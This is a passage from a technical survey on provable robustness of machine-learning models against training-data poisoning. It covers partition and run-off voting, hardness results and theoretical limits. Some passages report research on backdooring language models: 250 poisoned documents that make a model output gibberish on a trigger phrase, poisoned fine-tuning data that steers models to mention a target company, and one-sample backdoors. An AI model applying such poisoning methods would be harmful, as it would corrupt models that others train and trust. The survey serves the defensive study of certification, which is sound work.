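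Accuracy falls much less if only labels can be wrong, because all the models can then use features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 parts, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 89.0%, with a median budget of 392 wrong labels. On MNIST-1-7, a specialized version classified 95.5% of the test images correctly, and all of those predictions were robust to 5,952 wrong labels out of 13,007.

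Splitting works badly when labels are scarce. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, divided the labels of the citation network Cora-ML into 80 parts. Accuracy fell to about 40%, from 79% for a single model trained on all the labels. They then let each part's model label additional papers and train on its own guesses, which typically raised accuracy to between 70% and 80%. The proof still holds because each model guesses without using labels from other parts.

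All these proofs apply only to the ensemble, not to a single model trained on the whole training set, even if that model gives the same answer.

### Why the bound is only a lower bound

The formula assumes that changing one point in a part can switch the vote of the model trained on that part to any label. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, call this the unit-cost assumption. It is often too pessimistic because a model may keep its vote after losing a point. Counting votes is therefore sound but incomplete, so it can be fast for every base learner without contradicting the hardness results.

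An experiment by Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, suggests how large the difference can be. They poisoned 10% of the data used to fine-tune language models, to make the models mention a target such as the company Tesla. In the most successful case, the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model but only 5.7% on an ensemble of 20. The formula guarantees nothing against that much poisoning, because with 20 parts it covers at most ten changes.

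For removals, Hammoudeh and Lowd tighten the bound by retraining each part's model with each of its points left out in turn. This takes n + m training runs, all on small sets. If a model's vote never changes, an attacker needs at least two removals to change it. In the 35-to-15 example, 11 votes must change to alter the result if the leader wins ties. If each of the 35 models needs at least two removals, an attacker needs at least 22, so the prediction is robust at k = 21 instead of 10. If the models need different numbers of removals, we add up the 11 smallest.

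Mohgaonkar and colleagues do something similar for wrong labels, using their sorting method to find how many label changes it takes to make each model predict each label. Switching a model from the leading label to the rival narrows the gap between them by two. Switching it to a third label narrows the gap by one and usually takes a different number of label changes. Because the gap is a small whole number, a table of the fewest label changes needed for each reduction gives the answer in polynomial time.

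Fewer parts can be better with this method. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, half the correctly classified images were robust to 219 wrong labels with 10 parts and to 173 with 1,000. Both are below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reached with a different kind of model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that a single model trained on all the data often had more provably correct predictions than an ensemble of models of the same kind.

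Hammoudeh and Lowd use nearest neighbors to explain why splitting can hurt. Suppose a single nearest-neighbor model can withstand R changes. If we split the data into m parts and reduce the number of neighbors that vote in proportion, each small model can withstand about R/m changes. An attacker has to defeat only about half of the small models, which takes about R/2 changes in total. Splitting therefore makes sense mainly for learners that we cannot verify directly, such as deep networks.

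### Overlapping parts

Training each model on more data without reducing the number of models requires the parts to overlap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) instead uses overlap to train more models on the same amount of data each. It splits the data into md blocks and trains md models, giving each block to d of them. A single point can affect d models, but some of these may already vote for the rival, so the attacker gains nothing by changing them.

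We can give each block a score of 2 for every model it reaches that votes for the leader and 1 for every model it reaches that votes for a third label. Adding the highest scores until they close the gap gives a lower bound on the number of blocks the attacker needs. But if two blocks reach the same model, this method counts that model twice. To find the exact number, we have to choose blocks that together reach enough different models, which is a covering problem.

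A reduction from vertex cover shows why this is hard. Take a network with e edges and create a block of data for each vertex. For each edge, train a model on the blocks of its two endpoints, so that tampering with a block affects every model whose edge touches that vertex. Add e − 1 more models, each trained on its own separate block. Suppose that all 2e − 1 models vote for the same label and that every model trained on a tampered block changes its vote.

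The attacker needs e votes, and the blocks of a vertex cover reach all e edge models. Using the extra models doesn't reduce the number of blocks needed, because the attacker could replace each extra block with the block for an endpoint of an edge not yet reached. The smallest number of blocks therefore equals the size of the smallest vertex cover. A triangle, for example, gives five models, and the attacker can win the three votes needed with two blocks.

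Hammoudeh and Lowd study regression ensembles that predict the median of their models' outputs. To check whether a predicted house price could rise above some limit, they treat each model as voting "below" or "above". The median exceeds the limit only when most of the models' outputs do, so regression becomes a vote between two labels. If the models train on separate parts of the data, the vote gap gives the bound as before. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that finding the exact number of changes is NP-hard when the parts can overlap arbitrarily, because it is then equivalent to partial set cover, the problem of covering a given number of elements with as few sets as possible.

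A greedy method gives an approximate answer by repeatedly choosing the block that reaches the most new models. If it needs G blocks and no block reaches more than d models, the true minimum is at least

$$\frac{G}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1d}$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd used d = 17 for house prices in Ames, which makes the denominator about 3.4. A greedy solution of 30 blocks then proves only that at least 9 are necessary. This looseness usually cancels out the benefit of overlapping, so they use the lower bound from a time-limited integer program instead.

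Their best ensembles combined overlapping parts with the tighter count for removals. On the Ames data and a dataset on life expectancy, each with about 2,600 training points, half of the test predictions were provably accurate after any removal of 1% of the points. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 15% of the true price or three years of the true life expectancy. A nearest-neighbor method did worse for small removals but still guaranteed 30% of the Ames predictions against any removal of 4% of the points.

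The problem also becomes computationally hard again when one attack targets many predictions. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that its exact formulation of this problem is NP-hard for ensembles trained on subsets of the data. It speeds up the solution by breaking the problem into smaller ones.

### The strongest results so far

The strongest published results for added and removed images seem to come from *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023), which Mohgaonkar and colleagues still counted among the state of the art in 2026. The method first finds the two labels with the most votes, then counts how many models score each one above the other.

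Suppose 50 models give 20 votes to "cat", 16 to "dog" and 14 to "deer", with ties going to "cat". In an ordinary vote, "cat" is guaranteed to win if two models change, but not if three do, because the count could become 19 to 17 for "dog". Now suppose "cat" would win a run-off against either rival by 30 to 20. If three models change, "cat" still has at least 17 first-round votes. The other two labels cannot both have more than that, so "cat" reaches the run-off and wins it with at least 27 votes.

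In their strongest version, Rezaei and colleagues also train 16 or 32 models on each part with different random seeds and average their scores. With 50 parts, 47.6% of CIFAR-10 test images were correctly classified and provably robust to 20 changes, or 0.04% of the training set. The overlapping method achieved 19.9% for the same number of changes. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, the run-off method achieved 44.8% for 500 changes, or 0.8% of the training set.

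Ghitu and Wicker applied partitioning to a language model that chooses which of 150 software tools to use. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For half of the test prompts, making the ensemble choose a different tool would take at least 249 changes to the training data, or 0.5% of the examples. This bound doesn't cover poisoning of the original model's training data. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor takes 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

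Longer answers are harder to guarantee because a language model generates one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and changing one token can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker also fine-tuned models on human preferences between answers, splitting the data into 20 parts and using run-off voting. For one of these models, OLMo-1B, an average of 8.1 tokens at the start of an answer were guaranteed to stay the same if one example changed, and 0.8 tokens if nine changed.

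## Why the budgets proved so far are small shares of the training set

Most of the budgets proved so far are at or below 1% of the training set, and those for deep networks are far lower. The strongest result on CIFAR-10 covers 20 changes to the 50,000 training images, and only for about half of the test images.

A proof can stop at a small budget for four reasons, each with different evidence. The prediction may be fragile, in which case a counterexample exists and no sound method can succeed. The method may be too imprecise, in which case it finishes without a verdict, but a more precise method proves more on the same data. The solver may run out of time, in which case most running times are close to the limit. Finally, the budget may be near the most that any accurate learner can withstand, but a single run can't show this because it requires a theorem about all learners.

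### Predictions with a counterexample

Nearest neighbors give the clearest measurement of fragility because few of their predictions stay undecided. Li and colleagues also ran their three-step tool, which accounts for the tuning of K, at budgets far too large to check by enumeration. The table adds a column for the share of one class that the budget could remove if all classes were the same size.

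| Dataset | Training points | Budget | Share of all points | Share of one class | Robust | Fragile | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 135 | 3 | 2% | 7% | 86.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Digits | 1,617 | 16 | 1% | 10% | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| Activity recordings from smartphones | 9,784 | 97 | 1% | 6% | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% |
| Letter | 18,999 | 190 | 1% | 26% | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
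| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | 0.3% | 3% | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 150 | 0.3% | 3% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% |

On Letter and CIFAR10, the tool decided every prediction. The predictions it did not prove robust are fragile, so a better proof method could not add any proofs.

Letter has 26 classes, which helps explain its result. The most damaging removals take out points with the winning label, and 190 points are about a quarter of the examples of one letter. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because MNIST and CIFAR10 both have ten classes and the same share at risk, yet almost three times as many predictions are fragile on CIFAR10. Photographs of the same kind of object look less alike than handwritten copies of the same digit, so a CIFAR10 input's neighbors are more likely to have mixed labels.

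### How few points decide a vote

A nearest-neighbor prediction depends on a small part of the training set. If K is 11, the vote margin is at most 11, so six replacements are always enough to change the prediction. Six points are 0.01% of a training set of 60,000 and 0.001% of one with 600,000. A larger K can raise this limit, but a better proof method cannot. Gao and colleagues found that, with a large K, accuracy on MNIST stayed around 80% even when an attacker could make 100 replacements for each test image, or 0.17% of the training set.

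Changing a prediction by removing points takes more effort, because the next-nearest point replaces each one removed. Suppose K is 11, there are two labels, and 5% of the points around the input have the losing label. The sixth of these is about the 120th nearest point to the input, so the stability is about 120 − 11 = 109. Collecting ten times as much data from the same source makes the neighborhood denser but leaves its mix of labels the same. The stability therefore stays at about 109, while its share of the training set falls from 0.18% to 0.018%. The stability grows with the training set only if no points with the losing label are nearby, because the attacker then has to clear a whole region, which contains more points when the training set is larger.

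Neural networks can be as sensitive to a few training points as models that count neighbors. Gao and colleagues attacked several kinds of model by adding copies of the test image to the training set, labelled with the model's second choice. Networks that were more accurate on clean data tended to be more vulnerable, and nearest neighbors with a large K was less vulnerable. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two common ways to reduce overfitting, made the networks less accurate under attack. Gao and colleagues suggest that models which memorize their data are easier to mislead about one input. Each successful attack also produces a training set on which the prediction doesn't survive every removal, because taking out the added copies changes the answer back.

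A leaf in a decision tree serves the same role as the neighborhood, but in shallow trees it is much larger. If every split divides the data evenly, a tree of depth 4 trained on the 13,007 images of MNIST-1-7 has about 813 images in each leaf, or 6% of the data. If the splits stayed fixed, an attacker would have to remove nearly all the images in a pure leaf to change its prediction. Yet at this depth, Antidote proved only one prediction out of 100 robust to the removal of 128 images, about 1% of the data. Leaf size alone does not explain this result. Antidote's ranges may be too loose, or removing a few images may change the splits.

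If a tree grows until every leaf is pure, its leaves may contain only one or two points, so it may behave more like a nearest-neighbor rule with K = 1. Nobody seems to have measured exactly how many removals such trees withstand.

### Regressions that survive the loss of half the data

Provable budgets can also be large. In some of the regressions that Moitra and Rohatgi ran on the 506 Boston census tracts, the coefficient provably keeps its sign after the removal of any half of the data. All the points can contribute to a coefficient, not just those in one neighborhood, so an attacker has to remove enough of them to reverse the overall trend.

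The share of points that must be removed to eliminate a trend depends heavily on the trend's strength. Suppose a linear regression has no intercept and a single covariate x, which is −1 for half of the points and +1 for the others, and the labels y contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The estimated slope is then the average of the products xy, and the smallest removal that brings it to zero takes out the points with the largest products. In a large dataset, this means removing about 62% of the points if the true slope is 1 and about 4.5% if it is 0.1, and collecting more data changes neither share.

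A regression can still depend on a small group of points. Moitra and Rohatgi constructed datasets of 1,000 points in which only a small group, as few as 10, had a nonzero value for the covariate of interest. Without that group, the covariate's coefficient cannot be estimated, so the stability is at most the size of the group. The greedy method missed this because the full regression fits the group almost perfectly, which makes each of its points look unimportant. For small groups, the grid method found counterexamples about 30 times smaller than the greedy method did.

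### Loose bounds and time-outs

For regressions, a loose bound leaves a gap between the lower and upper bounds, such as the one between 8% and 27% in the Boston regression that controlled for the crime rate. The gap alone doesn't show which bound is loose, but a stronger method can, as Gurobi did for most of the Boston regressions.

Methods that only look for proofs are harder to judge, because "undecided" covers both fragile predictions and robust ones that the method missed. On the smartphone recordings, with a budget of 97, the bound from Jia and colleagues, which also allows for replacements, left every prediction undecided, although at least 71.8% were robust. Li and colleagues' 2022 method left 28.3% undecided there, and their later tool found counterexamples for 26.8%. On CIFAR10, both figures were 64.0%. The 2022 method therefore missed almost no robust predictions on these two datasets,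 but nobody could tell this from its output alone. It missed more on Iris, where it left 26.7% undecided and only 6.7% were shown to be fragile.

For decision trees with 0.5% of the COMPAS labels wrong, about 87% of the predictions have not been proved either robust or fragile.

The interval methods for gradient descent give a guarantee of 0% on every problem, which is another sign that their guarantees are loose. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this result to the small training sets, in which a single point has more weight in each update.

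With time-outs, by contrast, a method succeeds up to a certain number of points and then abruptly fails, whatever share of the training set that number is. On the Halfmoons data, for example, the solver's limit was only 5 wrong labels, even though that is a large share (5%) of the training set. Running times also approach the time limit, as they did for enumeration on Iris at k = 3.

The simplest test is to allow more time. If the lower bound keeps rising, the time limit was at least part of the problem. In branch and bound, however, the effect of the time limit is hard to separate from that of a loose relaxation, because a loose relaxation is often why the search runs out of time.

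### What no learner can avoid

Some budgets could not be proved even with perfect proof methods and unlimited computing time. Gao and colleagues study an attacker who knows the test input and may replace up to b of the n training examples. They consider classes of classifiers that are learnable from clean data, meaning that some learner reaches any desired accuracy, given enough examples, whenever a classifier in the class makes no errors. They prove that if b/n shrinks to zero as the training set grows, such a class is still learnable under attack, and the learner can prove that nearly all of its predictions are correct and robust.

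The learner takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the training set. For n training examples and b replacements, it uses about $\sqrt{bn}$ parts of about $\sqrt{n/b}$ examples each. With a million examples and 100 replacements, there are about 10,000 parts of 100 examples each, and the attacker can affect only 1 or 2% of the models. As b/n falls, each model gets more data and the attacker can affect a smaller share of the models. But if b is always 1% of n, each part has only about ten examples, and enlarging the training set does not improve the models.

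Gao and colleagues prove that no learner, voting or otherwise, can in general tolerate an attacker who changes a constant share of the training set. Their example uses linear classifiers with three features. The inputs lie on two circles, one directly above the other and equally far from the origin. Points on the upper circle are labelled +1 and points on the lower circle −1. To attack a point on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted plane through the origin separates the new labels perfectly, so they look like clean data from a different problem. Any learner that could solve that problem must get the attacked point wrong. With a budget of 1%, each arc needs to cover only 2.4 degrees, and the attacker can choose new arcs for every input.

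A learner can escape this result only by accepting some error on clean data. Building on work by Hanneke and others, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) describe how much error is necessary in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*. Let η be the share of examples the attacker may change and d the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. For linear classifiers without a bias term, d equals the number of features. If some classifier in the class makes no errors on clean data, the lowest error a learner can guarantee under attack is on the order of dη. With ten features and 0.1% of the data changed, this is about 1%, ignoring constants.

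Noisy labels make the problem much harder. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the unavoidable extra error is then about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, apart from logarithmic factors, which is 10% in the same example. Only randomized learners can achieve this. A deterministic learner can be wrong almost every time, even if the attacker changes only on the order of √n examples. Suppose a learner predicts the next toss of a fair coin by choosing the more common side in 10,000 earlier tosses. Without an attacker, it is right half the time, and no learner can do better. But an attacker who knows the next toss can make the prediction wrong about 98% of the time by changing at most 100 tosses. A randomized learner can limit the damage by raising its probability of answering "heads" gradually with the share of heads, so that 100 changes barely affect that probability.

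#### Linear classifiers on a sphere

These results allow for the worst distribution of inputs. Gao and colleagues also study an easier case, where the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and a flat boundary through the center separates the labels. The critical budget is then proportional to $n/\sqrt{d}$. They prove that, if the training set is large enough, about 99% of predictions are correct and provably robust at a budget of $n/(502\sqrt{d})$, and an attacker can make 99% of them wrong at a budget of $20n/\sqrt{d}$.

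| Features d | Budget with about 99% provably robust | Budget with 99% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% of the training set | 200% |
| 10,000 | 0.002% | 20% |

For 100 features, the attack needs twice as many examples as the training set contains, so the second result gives no information. The formula would also allow c = 13.5, but the attack would still need 135% of the training set. The two constants differ by a factor of about 10,000, so the theorems establish how the critical budget shrinks as d grows but not its value.

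The proof gives a more useful figure for individual inputs. Suppose an input is at an angle θ from the boundary, in radians. Tilting the boundary by θ changes the labels of a share θ/π of the sphere. If the attacker relabels about half of these points, the tilted boundary fits the data as well as the true one, so the prediction withstands changes to a share of about

$$\frac{\theta}{2\pi}$$

In high dimensions, nearly all points on a sphere are close to any boundary through its center. The median angle between a point and the boundary is 3.9 degrees with 100 features and 0.39 degrees with 10,000. Half of the predictions therefore withstand wrong labels on about 1.1% of the training points with 100 features and 0.11% with 10,000. Removals are about half as effective, because the attacker has to remove all the points between the two boundaries instead of relabelling half of them.

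### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit that would apply to every task. It conjectures that if even the most data-efficient learner needs q clean examples to predict an input accurately, no learner trained on n examples can withstand more than n/q added or removed examples, up to a constant factor. The reasoning is that if one example in q is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from will contain one poisoned example on average.

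If the conjecture is correct, we should expect small budgets for difficult tasks. A task that takes 1,000 examples to learn would allow budgets on the order of 0.1% of the training set, whatever its size. Splitting the data into parts of q examples gives n/q votes and can prove budgets of up to half that number, so under the conjecture no other learner could do better by more than a constant factor.

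Wang and colleagues prove the rule for two simple tasks. In the first, the inputs form k clearly separate groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes on the order of k examples, and swapping the labels of two groups changes about 2/k of the data. In the second, the learner has to memorize a separate label for each of m unrelated inputs. Seeing a particular input takes on the order of m examples, and an attacker only has to change the copies of that input, about 1/m of the data.

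They also present a third case, in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. They prove that learning takes at least some number m of examples, and that changing a 1/m share of the data is enough for an attack. But to confirm the conjecture, they would also have to show that about m examples are enough for learning.

The conjectured rule can fail when labels are noisy. Suppose a coin comes up heads 51% of the time, and the task is to say which side is more likely. The majority of about 4,100 tosses gives the right answer 90% of the time, so for a million tosses the conjectured limit would be on the order of 1,000,000/4,100, or about 240 changes. But heads lead by about 20,000, so an attacker must add about 20,000 tails to reverse the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows as the coin gets closer to fair, so no constant factor can correct the rule.

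*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) still calls the rule a conjecture, proved only for the two simple tasks. It adds that the rule may overestimate attacks on overall accuracy, since different inputs may require different poisoned examples. There seems to be no general proof, but the rates from Chornomaz and colleagues support the rule for worst-case distributions, because the share of poisoned data that a learner can tolerate at a given error is roughly the inverse of the number of clean examples needed to reach that error.

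The conjecture also suggests testing whether a small budget is unavoidable by trying a more data-efficient learner. Wang and colleagues trained the models in a partition vote on randomly altered copies of their images, using a better set of alterations than before. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed half as many images for the same accuracy, so the data could be split into twice as many parts, and the provable budgets roughly doubled. For traffic signs, the budgets more than tripled. The training method, and not only the task, had therefore limited the earlier budgets.

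### Whether small budgets are useful

An attack on a small share of the training set can still be realistic. In the Mexican microcredit trial, removing one household out of about 16,500 changes the sign of the result, so even a check with k = 1 is informative. The right budget depends on how an attacker gets access to the data. As the training set grows, k grows with it if a fixed share of contributors is dishonest, but may stay the same if the attacker has to spend effort or money on each poisoned example.

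There is evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data for large language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) inserted malicious documents into the training data to create a backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. In a post with the same title, two of the researchers, Davies and Gal (2025), report that as few as 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger one was trained on over 20 times more data. *The Small Sample Problem*, a blog post about the study, puts the 250 documents at about 420,000 of the larger model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

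A least-squares example illustrates why the size of the training set may not matter. Suppose one covariate is zero in all the clean data. A single poisoned point with a nonzero value there determines that covariate's coefficient, whether there are a thousand clean points or a billion. Predictions for ordinary inputs hardly change, but an attacker can control the prediction for any input where that covariate is nonzero. A rare trigger phrase is similar because it appears in almost no clean text. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample*, prove that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear regression, linear classification and two-layer neural networks, even if the attacker doesn't know everything about the training data.

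These attacks give upper bounds on stability. If 250 documents can create a backdoor, a model trained in the usual way on the poisoned data is fragile at k = 250 whenever the trigger appears, and no sound method can prove otherwise. Fewer documents might also be enough.

A partition vote could withstand 250 documents, but it would need about 500 models even if they all agreed. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 500 models would leave each with 520 million, which is very little for a language model. In fine-tuning, the 500 tool-choosing models from Ghitu and Wicker came close to the most that 500 votes can guarantee. More models might therefore allow a larger budget, as long as each still had enough data.

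The budget can also count contributors instead of examples. If all the examples from each contributor go into the same part, one dishonest contributor can affect only one vote, however many examples they submit. A budget of 20 contributors may cover thousands of examples.

### Verdicts side by side

The table compares some of the results for different learners. The budgets count different kinds of tampering.

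| Learner and data | n | Budget | Share | Verdict | Likely cause of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors, Letter | 18,999 | 190 removals | 1% | 5.6% robust, 94.4% fragile | Fragile predictions |
| Nearest neighbors, MNIST | 60,000 | 180 removals | 0.3% | 75% robust, 23% fragile, 2% undecided | Fragile predictions |
| Trees of depth 3, black-and-white MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 64 removals | 0.5% | 52% robust, 48% undecided | Loose ranges, perhaps some fragile predictions |
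| Trees, COMPAS | 4,629 | 23 wrong labels | 0.5% | 9.3% robust, 4% fragile, 87% undecided | Unknown |
| Least squares, Boston zoning with two controls | 506 | 22 removals | 4.3% | Robust, but fragile at 38 | Fragile soon after, with a small gap between the bounds |
| Least squares, economic growth | 3,895 | 28 removals | 0.7% | Robust, but fragile at 110 | Gap between the bounds |
| Linear model trained by gradient descent, Halfmoons | 100 | 5 wrong labels | 5% | Worst case found exactly, only bounds from 6 upward | Solver time |
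| Run-off vote of networks, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 20 additions or removals | 0.04% | 47.6% correct and robust | Each network needs many images |
| Vote of 500 language models, choice of tool | 50,000 | 248 changes | 0.5% | About half of prompts robust | Number of models |
| Single language model with 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 250 added documents | 0.00016% | Fragile when the trigger appears | Little clean data near the trigger |

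### Judging a claimed proof

Someone who reads that a prediction or a regression result is "certified" against k malicious points can check the following:

- Find out whether the budget counts removals, additions, replacements or wrong labels, and whether it starts from the clean data or the data in hand.
- Check that the proof covers the whole learner, including the choice of settings, the scaling of features and any network trained beforehand. If it assumes a fixed random seed or order of the data, it does not cover a new training run with different ones.
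- Make sure there is a lower bound on stability. A failed search for counterexamples is not a proof, even if the search was long.
- See whether the guarantee is certain, holds with high probability, or concerns only an average or an infinitely wide network.
- Convert the budget to both a number and a share, and compare it with the size of the smallest class or group that matters.
- Ask how many of the remaining predictions have counterexamples and how many are undecided, and whether the undecided runs finished or timed out.
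- If several predictions matter together, check whether the claim treats them one at a time or allows a single attack on all of them.
- Ask why k should be large enough for the way these data were collected. The proof can't answer that.
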